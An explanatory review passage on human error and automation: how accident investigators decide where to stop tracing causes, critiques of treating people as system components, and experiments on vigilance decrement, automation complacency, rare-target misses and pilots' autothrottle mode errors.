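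The same gap exists between a job as managers picture it and the job as people do it. Hollnagel and Dekker call these "work-as-imagined" and "work-as-done", and argue that planning can never close the gap entirely. Their example is the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The manufacturer insisted that pilots moving from earlier 737s needed no extra training. But the new aircraft had software, meant to smooth out its differences from the old ones, that could push the nose down. Neither the pilots nor their airlines knew about this software, so the pilots could hardly have had a correct mental model of it.

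As Bainbridge argued, automation makes it harder for operators to keep their mental models current. Researchers have used simulators to find errors in pilots' models of their automation and to study how these lead to mode errors, which are actions that would be right if the automation were in a different setting. Reading the gauges isn't always enough to correct a model, because several explanations may fit the same readings and the operator has to do something to find out which one is true.

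Competent operators have to experiment on a running process, sometimes during an emergency. A low reading on a pressure gauge, for example, might mean a stuck gauge nine times in ten and a leak one time in ten. An operator opens a valve slightly to see whether the reading moves. This is harmless if the gauge is stuck, but makes a leak worse. If ten operators in ten plants do this, nine will probably find a stuck gauge and carry on, and nobody will write a report. The tenth will cause a spill, and the report will state that the operator opened a valve during a leak.

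The report would be accurate but would describe the situation in terms the operator could not have used. People who know how something turned out tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In *Behind Human Error*, a report on error in computerised work, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) describe only a loose link between how well people decide and how things turn out. They warn that knowing the result distorts judgements about the decision.

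Allowing for hindsight doesn't always favour the operator. If a mechanic could have tested the gauge in two minutes, opening the valve was a needless risk, and the nine operators who opened it without a spill took the same risk as the one who caused a spill. A fair judge would compare each operator's action with the other options available at the time and treat all ten alike, but organisations seldom hear about the nine.

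### Where the search for causes stops

Every cause of an accident has causes of its own, so an investigator has to stop tracing them somewhere. Rasmussen pointed out that the stopping point depends on the investigation's purpose, and he called the principles for choosing it stop rules. An investigator who wants to explain the accident stops at a familiar kind of abnormal event that makes the outcome understandable. One who wants to assign blame looks for a person who could have acted differently. One who wants to prevent the next accident stops at something people know how to change.

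Leplat and Rasmussen illustrate their method with a lorry driver whose usual vehicle had broken down. The replacement was unfamiliar and overloaded, and its brakes turned out to be faulty. Road repairs had closed his normal route, and the detour took him down an unexpectedly steep hill. He lost control, failed to follow a bend, hit a wall and was badly injured.

This is almost enough to explain the accident. An overloaded lorry with bad brakes ran away on a steep hill, and anyone who has driven a heavy vehicle will understand why. An insurance clerk could close the file without asking who had last inspected the brakes. The search for causes would go further only if something were still puzzling, for instance if the brakes had been new.

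Assigning blame requires different facts from explaining what happened. A hill or a brake cannot be at fault, so people looking for someone to blame consider the driver. Whether they blame him depends on what he knew. If he had noticed the state of the brakes or the overload and drove anyway, many people would hold him responsible. Otherwise they would turn to the person who loaded the lorry or the mechanic who neglected it. The story doesn't establish what any of these people knew, so an explanation could satisfy the clerk while a court would still have to find out most of what it needed.

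Leplat and Rasmussen draw the lorry accident as a tree of variations, or departures from normal work. An arrow from one event to another means that the later event would not have happened without the earlier one. They then search the tree for places where a change could prevent such an accident. An alarm could warn of overloading, and drivers could be given an easy way to check the weight. The company could change how it allocates replacement lorries, reorganise its maintenance department and inspect brakes regularly. Road signs could give better information about slopes.

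Leplat and Rasmussen reject some plausible remedies. Making the hill less steep would help on only one road. Teaching drivers how load and slope interact probably wouldn't work, because a skilled driver does not stop to calculate. Once the lorry is running away, the driver knows about the problem and needs real practice in emergency procedures more than verbal instruction. Leplat and Rasmussen look for someone in the organisation who makes the relevant decision consciously. For overloading, that may be whoever sets the delivery schedules and the drivers' pay. They also propose seat belts and lorry bodies that absorb an impact, which would protect the driver even if every cause of the crash remained.

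Identifying the "real" cause is of limited use for prevention. Suppose that one lorry trip in 10 is overloaded, one in 100 has bad brakes and one in 50 includes a steep detour, all independently. All three coincide once in 50,000 trips. Halving any one of them halves the risk, so the company may as well begin with whichever is cheapest to halve. In practice, the three problems are unlikely to be independent. If a company that neglects its brakes also overloads half the lorries that have bad ones, the combination occurs once in 10,000 trips, and better management might reduce both problems together.

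After an accident, it is easy to think of ways it could have been prevented, but some of them would help only once. Leplat and Rasmussen therefore suggested overlaying the trees of many similar accidents and keeping the changes that would have helped repeatedly. They wanted people who knew the normal work to take part, since only those people could tell what had been unusual. They offered the method as an outline whose practical value still needed evaluation. The lorry example shows how the method generates remedies, but not whether those remedies reduce accidents.

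Stop rules also affect a statistic often used to argue for automation. Read and colleagues note that safety writers commonly attribute between 50% and 90% of accidents to human failure, depending on the industry, and that the American road safety agency assigned 94% of crashes to the driver. A database that stops at the last person to act would record the lorry crash as driver error, while one that went a step further back would record a maintenance failure. Neither entry would be false, but a total built from such entries can't be used to work out how many crashes would be prevented if a computer were driving, particularly if the same company still maintained the brakes.

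### Fault, regress and deliberate violations

Many people find the mismatch theory too forgiving. SHP Online, a British health and safety magazine, carried the objection that on this view "a person can never be at fault", because the system always compels people to act as they do. Rasmussen and colleagues' classification of the causes of error includes sickness and "intrinsic human variability", which come from the person, as well as distractions and excessive demands. The SHP Online article nonetheless attributed to Rasmussen the belief that outside forces cause all human errors.

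The theory also leaves room for individual responsibility. A company can fit shaped levers to its aircraft and still dismiss a pilot who flies drunk, because preventing errors and judging people are separate activities with different stop rules. The two may conflict somewhat in practice, since operators who expect punishment are less likely to report the mistakes that designers need to know about.

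A more serious worry is that the theory can fit any error and so explain none. After an operator has failed, one can always claim that the task demanded too much. To avoid this, each claim of a mismatch should be treated as a prediction. If the task is the problem, then changing the task and leaving the people alone should make the error rarer. Chapanis's change to the levers met this test, as far as the surviving accounts show. If pilots had kept retracting the wheels by mistake after the levers had different shapes, he would have been wrong about the cause.

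Another difficulty is that designers are people too. *Behind Human Error* opens with a parable about an operator who blows up a machine by entering the number meant for screen A when it shows screen B. Some "enlightened people" blame the managers and designers rather than the operator. The designers protest that they followed the rules of their profession, while others plead deadlines, budgets and ignorance of the consequences. A small voice reminds the enlightened people that they have the benefit of hindsight, and they don't know how to reply.

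The designers have a point. If hindsight makes operators look more foolish than they were, it must do the same to designers, whose task may also have been badly matched to them. Blame could then pass from the designer to the manager, and from the manager to the owner or the regulator, with no natural end.

An investigator who wants to prevent accidents doesn't need to find the end of the chain of causes. It is often better to intervene with the designer than with the operator, regardless of who is guilty, because the designer has months to think about a decision that the operator must make in seconds, and one change to a drawing can help thousands of operators. The enlightened people in the parable also hesitate over whether the proposed changes are worth their cost. Theory alone can't tell them, because the answer depends on how often the error occurs and how much harm it does.

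Deliberate violations fit the theory less well. Suppose the lorry driver knew that he was overloaded but drove anyway because the company paid him by the load. He was able to obey the rule, so his violation is hard to describe as a mismatch between the task and his abilities. Leplat and Rasmussen deal with such cases by looking at payment policies, schedules and supervision, which in effect widens the task to include the pressures around it.

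Rasmussen developed this further in 1997. In his model, as Read and colleagues summarise it, management pressure pushes people towards efficiency and their own preferences draw them towards less effort, so their working habits drift towards the limit of acceptable performance. This would explain why whole groups of conscientious workers come to break the same rule, a pattern much like that of the B-17 pilots. Hollnagel and Dekker add that breaking a procedure can be safer than following it when its writers did not foresee the situation.

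The theory still does not cover some violations, such as sabotage or a lorry driver racing other lorries for fun. Task design does not explain either, although a speed limiter might help with the driver. It seems better to accept this limit than to stretch "mismatch" to cover every possible motive.

### People as components

Hollnagel and Dekker's deeper objection is that human factors specialists treat people as parts of a machine. They trace the comparison to *Man a Machine*, a 1747 treatise by the French physician La Mettrie, and think that digital computers made it nearly irresistible. Because engineers make the comparison in engineering terms, people usually seem like slow and unreliable components.

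Hollnagel and Dekker criticise training with an older comparison to Procrustes, the innkeeper of Greek legend who stretched his guests or cut off their legs to fit the bed. Training makes people "shorter" when it restricts them to prescribed actions and "longer" when it adds specialised skills. The theory of mismatch began as an attempt to change the task, which is the bed in this comparison, instead of the person. But a designer who fits a task to a person still assumes that the characteristics of both can be known in advance. Hollnagel and Dekker doubt this because real working conditions are never quite what the designer imagined.

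When the target setting for the operator's dial is correct, a designer is right to reduce any scatter around it. But if conditions have changed and the official target is now wrong, an operator who departs from it may be the only person in the plant who gets the setting right. A device that forced everyone to the target would prevent these useful departures as well as the slips. Hollnagel and Dekker defend variability because it allows such departures.

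According to Technology's Stories' *The Human as a System Component in Nuclear Installations*, Rasmussen introduced the operator as a component of the system partly because people are flexible. Designers cannot foresee every combination of rare faults, and equipment to deal with each of them may cost too much, so a person who can improvise has a decisive advantage. But he also worried about this flexibility. He called the human element "the imp of the system" because nobody can predict what an inventive person will do after misreading an unfamiliar situation.

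Engineers also have a practical reason to treat people as components some of the time. If a plant relies on a human backup to close a valve within five minutes, its safety analysis needs an estimate of how often that person will fail to do so. If an engineer refuses on principle to make the estimate, the plant still depends on that person, but the analysis doesn't show how much.

The two sides are closer than their language suggests. Leplat and Rasmussen define an error as variation beyond what a task can tolerate. Hollnagel and Dekker want to keep the variability of work "within acceptable limits", though without relying on constraint and compliance. In both views, somebody must decide what is acceptable. They disagree mostly over whether to widen the limits by making the task more tolerant or to narrow what people do, and Rasmussen, like his critics, often favoured making the task more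 tolerant.

Hollnagel has held both positions. In 1981 he helped produce the flow chart for classifying operators' malfunctions. Read and colleagues report that two years later he questioned whether human error existed as a phenomenon and called for studying how people make decisions and adjust their performance.

Leveson has disputed Hollnagel's account of what engineers do. Hollnagel distinguishes Safety-I, which concentrates on preventing accidents, from Safety-II, which studies how everyday work usually goes right. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) replied that his description of Safety-I bore little or no resemblance to safety engineering as people had practised it for at least 70 years. She wrote this four years before his paper with Dekker, but her objection is still relevant to that paper, because showing that the machine analogy is poor doesn't establish how many working engineers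 rely on it.

### The range of current views

Read and colleagues find no agreed meaning of "human error" among specialists. Some textbooks of the early 1990s defined it as an incorrect belief or action, or as an undesirable decision. These definitions imply that someone can identify the correct action independently of the circumstances. Other researchers start from local rationality and ask why the action made sense to the person at the time, given their knowledge and goals. The operator who opened the valve to test the gauge looks mistaken under the textbook definitions, but the action may seem sensible given what the operator knew and was trying to do.

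Systems thinkers go further and hold that an accident in a complex organisation can't be attributed to one person's error. They say accidents arise from interactions among people, equipment, managers and regulators, so investigators have to study the whole system. Read and colleagues favour this position, and though they grant that research on individual error has been useful, they want specialists to move on to the failures of systems. They also concede that "system failure" is a human judgement, since a system simply functions, and people call the result a failure when it isn't what they wanted. Courts and the news media have mostly kept looking for the individual responsible.

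Read and colleagues support the change by pointing out that accident rates in aviation, road transport and rail have stopped falling in many richer countries. They infer that the traditional approach has dealt with the errors it can, leaving the systemic ones. They may be right, but a rate can also level off because the easy improvements have all been made, or because so few accidents remain that further progress is hard to detect.

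The systems view is also harder to test than the older claim about levers. Chapanis could change two handles, leave the rest of the aircraft alone and see whether pilots still confused them. An investigator who blames the interactions of a whole airline can't run a similar test, because there is no otherwise identical airline without those interactions to use for comparison.

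## Laboratory experiments on watching automation

Laboratory research on the monitor's role grew out of a wartime problem.

### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its operators were missing German submarines on their airborne radars, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review of this research. Mackworth replaced the radar screen with something like a clock. A pointer moved round a blank dial one step each second, but 12 times in each half-hour it jumped two steps at once. Volunteers watched it for two hours and reported every double jump they saw.

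Mackworth published the results in 1948 and 1950. Detections fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour, or roughly one more missed signal in every 12, and then declined more slowly for the rest of the watch. The volunteers still detected most of the double jumps at the end, so Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention is a stronger claim than the experiment supports.

Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent this vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a history of 75 years of experiments, report that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. A telephone call during the watch, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline. This fits the theory of human-task mismatch, because changing the task worked better than urging people to try harder. Poor work discipline is unlikely to be the explanation,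 since later researchers found similar declines in rats and jumping spiders. Caffeine helped both animals.

### Poorer perception or greater reluctance

A volunteer who reports fewer signals late in a watch may have become worse at seeing them, or may see them as well as before but have become less willing to report anything doubtful. The number of detections alone can't show which has happened.

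In the early 1960s psychologists began to separate the effects of caution and perception with signal detection theory, which considers false alarms as well as hits. The theory assumes that every event, signal or not, leaves an impression of some strength on the observer. Signals leave stronger impressions on average, but the strength varies, so an ordinary event sometimes feels like a signal. The observer reports a signal whenever the impression is stronger than some threshold. If the observer becomes more cautious, the threshold rises, and hits and false alarms both fall. If perception gets worse, signals become harder to tell from other events, and the observer can keep up the number of hits only by accepting more false alarms.

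Two formulas turn this into measurements. In both, z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The first quantity, d′, is the observer's sensitivity, measured as the distance in standard deviations between the average signal and the average non-signal. The second, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the point halfway between those averages. A positive c means the observer is reluctant to report a signal.

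Suppose an observer early in a watch reports 85% of the signals and gives false alarms on 5% of the other events. Since z(85%) is 1.04 and z(5%) is −1.64, sensitivity (d′) is 2.68 and caution (c) is 0.30. Later in the watch, the observer reports 70% of the signals and gives false alarms on 2% of the other events, so d′ is 2.58 and c is 0.76. Sensitivity has hardly changed, but the observer has become much more cautious. If only caution had changed, hits would still have fallen to 72%, so caution accounts for about 13 of the 15 percentage points lost.

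More caution isn't necessarily bad. If a watch contains 10 signals and 1,000 other events, an observer at the early rates would on average catch 8.5 signals and raise 50 false alarms. At the later rates, the observer would catch 7 and raise 20. Whether avoiding 30 false alarms is worth missing 1.5 signals depends on how serious each kind of error is. If a missed signal is a submarine, the trade probably isn't worth it, but the air force might then do better to change its instructions on doubtful signals than to shorten watches.

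### What drives the decline

Researchers who first applied signal detection theory disagreed about why detections decline during a watch. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory attributed the decline to a stricter threshold for reporting a signal. In the same year Jane Mackworth and Taylor, whose volunteers watched for brief pauses in a moving clock hand, found that sensitivity (d′) fell during the watch. As Klein and Feltmate point out, detections did not decline in Broadbent and Gregory's experiment, which makes it an odd basis for explaining the decrement. But Broadbent and Gregory again found no fall in sensitivity in further experiments in 1965, which used slightly brighter flashes as signals.

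By 1977 John Swets, one of the developers of detection theory, had reviewed several dozen applications of it to vigilance. He found that people consistently became more cautious about reporting signals as a watch went on, and that this often explained the whole decline in detections. Sensitivity fell less often, and statistically significant falls were about 20%.

Raja Parasuraman then tried to identify the tasks in which sensitivity does fall. In one experiment he played sounds at 15 or 30 a minute. Some volunteers listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, so each sound contained everything they needed. Others listened for a tone slightly louder than usual, so they had to remember how loud the usual tone was. Hits and false alarms fell in all four combinations of task and rate. Sensitivity fell only for those who had to remember the usual tone while the sounds came quickly. Many control-room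 tasks probably also depend on memory, since an operator often has to compare a reading with one that is no longer on the screen.

In 1995 Judi See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell across a wider variety of tasks than Parasuraman's experiment had suggested. The average effect size was 0.71 (the fall divided by a measure of the random variation in people's scores). They concluded that a real loss of sensitivity was much more common than researchers had believed.

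Thomson and colleagues later argued that many of the recorded losses could be artefacts, because people rarely give false alarms in easy tasks. Suppose an observer's true d′ is 4 throughout a watch, while c rises from 1 to 1.5. Hits fall from 84% to 69%. The true false-alarm rate falls too, but in 200 ordinary events the observer will most likely give no false alarms either early or late in the watch. The formula can't use a rate of zero, so experimenters often count half a false alarm, which makes the rate 0.25% both times. The measured d′ then drops from 3.81 to 3.31, although the observer perceives the signals as well as before.

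To test the idea, Thomson and colleagues asked people to pick out words for four-legged animals. In one version, some of the non-target words named animals without four legs, which led to more false alarms. When the researchers analysed only the responses to the targets and to these other animal words, people still grew more cautious, but the apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared.

A simpler possible explanation is that observers sometimes look away, doze or daydream for a minute. They report nothing during these lapses, so hits and false alarms both fall, which can be mistaken for a mixture of caution and poor perception. When researchers reanalysed a large set of experiments with a method that allows for lapses, they found evidence for lapses in place of the earlier evidence for a loss of sensitivity.

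Klein and Feltmate still think sensitivity may fall in some tasks. In their own experiment, it fell from about 0.905 to 0.886 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but simulations have shown that growing caution can produce a spurious fall on that scale. The evidence for growing caution is stronger and covers more kinds of task. Part of this caution may come from learning. One analysis of 30 studies found that volunteers tend to expect too many signals at first and then reduce their reports to match the number that actually occur. People may therefore miss more signals in the second half-hour partly because they have learned how rare signals are.

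### Watching while doing other work

Mackworth's volunteers had nothing else to do, but most operators have other work. An operator may also have good reason to believe that the automation is working properly. Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its real failure rate warrants. The coding manual for NASA's aviation incident reports used a vaguer definition that began with "self-satisfaction".

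Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, reported an experiment in which 24 adults worked on a simple flight simulation. They used a joystick to keep a target centred and pumped fuel between tanks while a computer monitored four gauges for them. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. When the computer detected one, a red light came on and the computer fixed the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the volunteer had ten seconds to notice the displaced pointer and press a key before the program cleared the fault.

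For some volunteers, the computer detected the same number of faults in every ten-minute block, either 14 of the 16 or 9. For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block. The experimenters told all the volunteers to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but also told them that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any faults it missed.

The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in each of the 11 that followed. The volunteers whose computer varied in reliability were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while those whose computer was constant continued to catch few. In the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched off the computer's monitoring. The constant group then improved but did not catch up with the other group.

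In their 1993 journal paper, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh also tested volunteers who had only the gauges to watch. These volunteers detected the failures very efficiently, whether or not the computer's reliability varied. Poor detection therefore came from combining trusted automation with other work that needed attention. Freeing people for other work is roughly how designers justify automation.

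The volunteers whose computer always missed seven faults per block did no better than those whose computer always missed two. With 24 people divided among four patterns of reliability, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between these two groups, so the result is weak evidence that people respond more to changes in reliability than to its level.

Even two failures in ten minutes is a lot. Robert Molloy and Parasuraman therefore ran an experiment in 1996 where the automation failed only once in a session. People were more likely to miss the failure if they had other tasks, and if it came late in the session. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) also tested whether operators would notice a single failure, but over three sessions. Having only one failure is closer to real work, but it gives the experimenter only one result per person. If 12 of 24 volunteers notice the failure, the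 true proportion could plausibly be from about 30% to 70%.

### How often a person should look

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed fault does not prove complacency. Someone with several things to watch has to divide their attention, and a sensible person will look less often at whatever seldom goes wrong, so even an ideal observer will miss some faults. They argued that calling people complacent means nothing unless one can state how often they should have looked.

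In Parasuraman's experiment, each fault disappeared after ten seconds, so a volunteer who wanted to catch them all had to look at the gauges at least every ten seconds, or 60 times in a block. When the computer missed two faults per block, the volunteer had to look 30 times for every fault caught, and each look took some attention away from the joystick and fuel tasks. A volunteer who looked every 30 seconds would have caught about a third of the faults. It is hard to call that negligent when the experimenters had told volunteers to concentrate on the other tasks.

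The difference between the groups is harder to explain away, because the constant and varying computers missed the same number of faults on average (4.5 per block, pooling the two constant groups), yet the volunteers with the varying computer caught far more of them. In the constant group's defense, one could argue that unpredictable reliability gives people a good reason to look more often, to find out how reliable the computer currently is. The experiment can't settle this, since it recorded what people detected but not where they looked.

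Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey answered the objection in 2008 by measuring checking directly. Their volunteers ran a simulated life-support plant with a computer aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers supplied the missing standard by identifying which readings a person needed to see to confirm each diagnosis, then recorded which of these the person opened. The volunteers checked less than they needed to, but those who had seen the aid make mistakes during training checked more than those who had only received a warning about mistakes.

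Under this strict standard, anything less than a full check counts as complacent, even when the aid is nearly always right. The standard works well for comparing two training methods, but less well for deciding whether a particular person was foolish. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this and similar work in 2010, including eye-tracking studies. They concluded that complacency occurs mainly when manual tasks compete with the automation for attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not remove it.

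### Rare targets

People who have to look at every item, such as baggage screeners, do not have to decide how often to check, but they may still miss what they are looking for. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers search cluttered pictures for a tool among other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did. In the last condition, 12 volunteers each searched 2,000 pictures, about 20 of which contained a tool.

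Wolfe and colleagues proposed that people who keep finding nothing give up each search sooner. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected instead that people saw the tool but had already pressed the "nothing there" key out of habit. They repeated the experiment with 20 young adults and got almost the same result, with misses rising from 10% to 31% as tools became rarer. But half the volunteers had an extra key for correcting their previous answer. After corrections, they missed 4% of the common tools and 10% of the rare ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

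Being able to undo an answer clearly matters, as Leplat and Rasmussen's account of environments that do not allow immediate correction would predict. But in later experiments with realistic images of baggage, people still missed rare weapons even when they could go back and change their answers. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers took less than three seconds over most pictures, and a slip of the finger is a more likely explanation for errors at that speed than for those of a radiologist who spends a minute on an X-ray.

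In tasks hard enough to yield a useful number of false alarms, rare targets mostly make people less willing to report a target, while sensitivity stays about the same. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, still describes a fall in both hits and false alarms as the typical pattern. The main change during a long watch is similar, and both may result from what people learn to expect.

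The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs's analysis of results from a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the difference may be because players did not recognise items they had hardly ever seen.

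### Bursts of practice and brief returns to manual control

Researchers have had little success in making people better at finding rare targets. In one series of experiments, Wolfe and colleagues tried several methods, including having people search in pairs, making them respond more slowly and mixing in common targets. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only method that helped was interrupting the work with bursts of searches in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. This method also produced more false alarms, as one would expect if the bursts made people less cautious about reporting targets without improving their ability to detect them.

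More recently, experimenters have reduced misses by adding known targets to the task and telling people afterwards whether they had found them. The benefit was greater for kinds of target that were added often. Operators who are always tested with the same five simulated faults may therefore improve most at finding those five.

The corresponding remedy for people watching automation is to give them the task back for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested two ways of deciding when to do so. In the model-based method, everyone took over at a point the designers had chosen in advance. In the performance-based method, the system returned the task only to people whose monitoring had become poor. Both methods improved monitoring after the automation resumed.

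Bainbridge proposed a short spell of manual control in every shift to preserve skill, and this result adds another reason for it. In the experiment, manual control made people better at noticing the automation's failures, perhaps because it reminded them what the gauges looked like when something was wrong. It may also have helped simply as an interruption, like the telephone call in Mackworth's experiments. A designer would want to know which, because if an interruption is enough, a telephone call would be cheaper and safer than putting a chemical plant under manual control.

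Switching between automatic and manual control could also do harm if people performed badly each time they took over. In a separate experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had people alternate between the two in ten-minute blocks and found no lasting loss of performance on the return to manual control. Ten minutes is probably too short for people to lose their skill with a joystick, so the finding gives little reassurance about an operator who has been watching the automation for a year.

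### From volunteers to operators

Many of the volunteers in these experiments were students or other people with no professional experience of the task. The gauge-watchers in the 1992 experiment had ten minutes of practice. Professionals may also miss rare targets, even though they know more and have more to lose by missing something. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, looked for the rare-target effect among specialists who read breast X-rays. Over nine months they slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service, as *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* explains. The specialists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases had cancer, and missed a much smaller share.

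That is good evidence that the effect extends beyond students, although the radiologists in the later session also knew they were taking part in a study, and their false alarms could not lead to real patients being recalled. Fleck and Mitroff cite an earlier laboratory experiment in radiology that found no significant effect of how common the disease was. Readers in a laboratory may be equally alert to common and rare diseases because they know they are being tested.

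The sessions were also short. Two hours is long for an experiment, but an operator may work a 12-hour night shift on a plant they have watched for years. Operators also have colleagues, alarms and reasons to get up and walk about, none of which Mackworth's volunteers had. A real fault also tends to stay on the display until somebody deals with it, so an operator who misses a leaking tank at first can still notice it five minutes later. In Parasuraman's experiment, the faults disappeared after ten seconds. Counting a fault as missed after so short a time makes people look worse than they might be in a control room.

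The failure rates probably distort the results in the other direction. Even the more reliable computer missed two faults every ten minutes, or 12 an hour. An automatic system that fails once in 1,000 hours fails 12,000 times less often. If people miss a larger share of failures as failures become rarer, as the search experiments suggest, the laboratory figures will overstate how well people would monitor such a system. This is hard to check in a laboratory, because observing an average of one failure for each of 24 volunteers at that rate would take 24,000 hours of watching.

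## Simulator experiments on understanding automation and taking over from it

The laboratory experiments on monitoring mostly tested whether people notice a fault. Simulators also let researchers study how operators then try to work out what the machine is doing and take control of it.

### Knowing how a device works

Operators may not need to understand their equipment. Almost everyone can make a phone call without knowing how the telephone network works. *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (Kieras and Bovair, 1983) used this example to introduce an experiment with a small control panel.

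The panel had a power switch, a selector knob, two buttons and four indicator lights, and the goal was to make one of the lights flash. Twenty volunteers learned ten procedures by rote, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. Another twenty learned the same procedures after studying an explanation based on *Star Trek*, in which the panel fired a spaceship's phasers. Power flowed through a booster into two accumulators, and the knob selected which accumulator supplied the phasers.

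The volunteers with the explanation learned each procedure in 194 seconds on average, compared with 270 for the rote group. This saved them about 760 seconds over the ten procedures, but they had spent 1,141 seconds learning the explanation, so their training took about six minutes longer. But after a week they performed 78% of the test trials correctly, compared with 71% for the rote group. Some procedures contained unnecessary steps, and the volunteers with the explanation found a shortcut in 48% of the trials that allowed one, compared with 16% for the rote group.

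The explanation also made one kind of error more common. Volunteers who had learned it sometimes looked at the lights, wrongly concluded that the device could not work, and never pressed the firing button. They did this about 49 times over the three tests, compared with about 15 in the rote group, although they made far fewer errors in total. A mental model lets people draw conclusions without trying things out, and some of those conclusions will be wrong.

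In a second experiment, volunteers had to discover the procedures themselves. Those who knew the explanation did so in almost the fewest possible steps, while the others needed much more trial and error to arrive at similar procedures. In *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, Kieras concluded from later work that an explanation helps if people can infer the exact procedure from it. Knowing the system's overall purpose or its general principles made no important difference. A pilot would probably benefit more from a diagram showing what moves the throttles at each point in a takeoff than from a lecture on autopilot theory.

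### A mode error during takeoff

Many pilots in the early 1990s lacked that knowledge about the throttles. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, tested 20 airline pilots on a Boeing 737-300 trainer. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits, and six were finishing their training on the aircraft. Each pilot flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco while an instructor gave them tasks and asked how the automation would behave.

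Fewer than six of the pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route. On seven less familiar tasks, more than 14 showed gaps in their knowledge. One such task was to describe how they would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. The autothrottle moves the thrust levers automatically, and its behaviour changes partway through the takeoff.

At the start, the pilot pushes the levers forward and presses a button. The autothrottle enters a mode labelled N1, in which it moves the levers to takeoff thrust and returns them there if the pilot moves them. At 64 knots it automatically switches to a mode labelled THR HOLD, in which it leaves the levers where they are and the pilot can move them freely.

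Suppose a pilot decides to stop at 70 knots, when the autothrottle is in THR HOLD. The pilot pulls the levers back and brakes, and the aircraft slows down. At 40 knots the autothrottle is still in N1, so if the pilot does the same, it pushes the levers forward again. The engines then work against the brakes while the pilot believes the thrust is off. This is a mode error, because pulling the levers back works in THR HOLD but not in N1. To prevent it, the pilot has to disconnect the autothrottle.

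Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out that step. When the instructor asked about it, three realised their mistake and two suggested holding the levers back by hand, just in case. One of the four who had included the step thought it was standard procedure and didn't know what it was for. Normal flying would seldom correct the misunderstanding, because pilots see the levers move forward again only if they abandon a takeoff below 64 knots.

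The pilots were only answering a question, so the result doesn't show that 80% of them would have failed to stop. Some said afterwards that they would have held the levers back. Sarter and Woods doubted this, because pilots who didn't expect the levers to move would have no reason to hold them. In practice, a pilot might still feel a lever moving and react in time.

The labels on the main attitude display would have helped only pilots who knew what to expect from them. Five of the 20 pilots could name both labels that appear during the takeoff. On the approach to landing, only three could recall all three ways of leaving the automatic approach mode, and seven knew none.

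A label can also be ambiguous. Feary and Roth (2014), in *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems*, note that on a Boeing 737 that crashed near Amsterdam in 2009, one autothrottle label stood for two different behaviours, only one of which the crew would have expected. Reading the label more carefully would not have told them which behaviour was active.

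### Where pilots look

Pilots might miss a change of mode because they don't look at the label, or because they look at it without understanding what it means. Better scanning habits would solve only the first problem. In *What's it doing now?*, a presentation for Boeing, Mumaw (2000) suspected that a lack of knowledge was a large part of the trouble. Pilots learned a limited set of procedures for using the automation, but had no framework for reasoning about why it behaved as it did or when to use each mode. He wanted training to give them a mental model that was "simple but complete".

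Mumaw, Sarter and Christopher Wickens recorded the eye movements of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots from two American airlines on a simulated one-hour flight. Changes of runway and altitude during the flight required the pilots to reset the automation. At three points the experimenters also altered a mode label to see whether the pilots would notice. After the flight, they tested each pilot's understanding of the automation.

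The results, published in 2007, supported both explanations. The pilots looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, much more than at the mode labels. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was on, or to notice when the automation changed mode by itself. At other times they looked at a label but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft.

Watching speed and altitude closely is sensible, since an aircraft can crash if either is badly wrong. But these readings may show a problem late, just as the water level in a tank can stay normal while its controller makes up for a leak. A pilot who immediately notices that the automation is in the wrong mode can correct it before the aircraft leaves its intended path.

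Eye tracking has a basic weakness as a measure of understanding. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* points out that people can look at a display without becoming aware of what it shows, and can know things they have not looked at. The 2007 study provided stronger evidence than eye tracking alone because it also recorded what the pilots did and tested what they knew.

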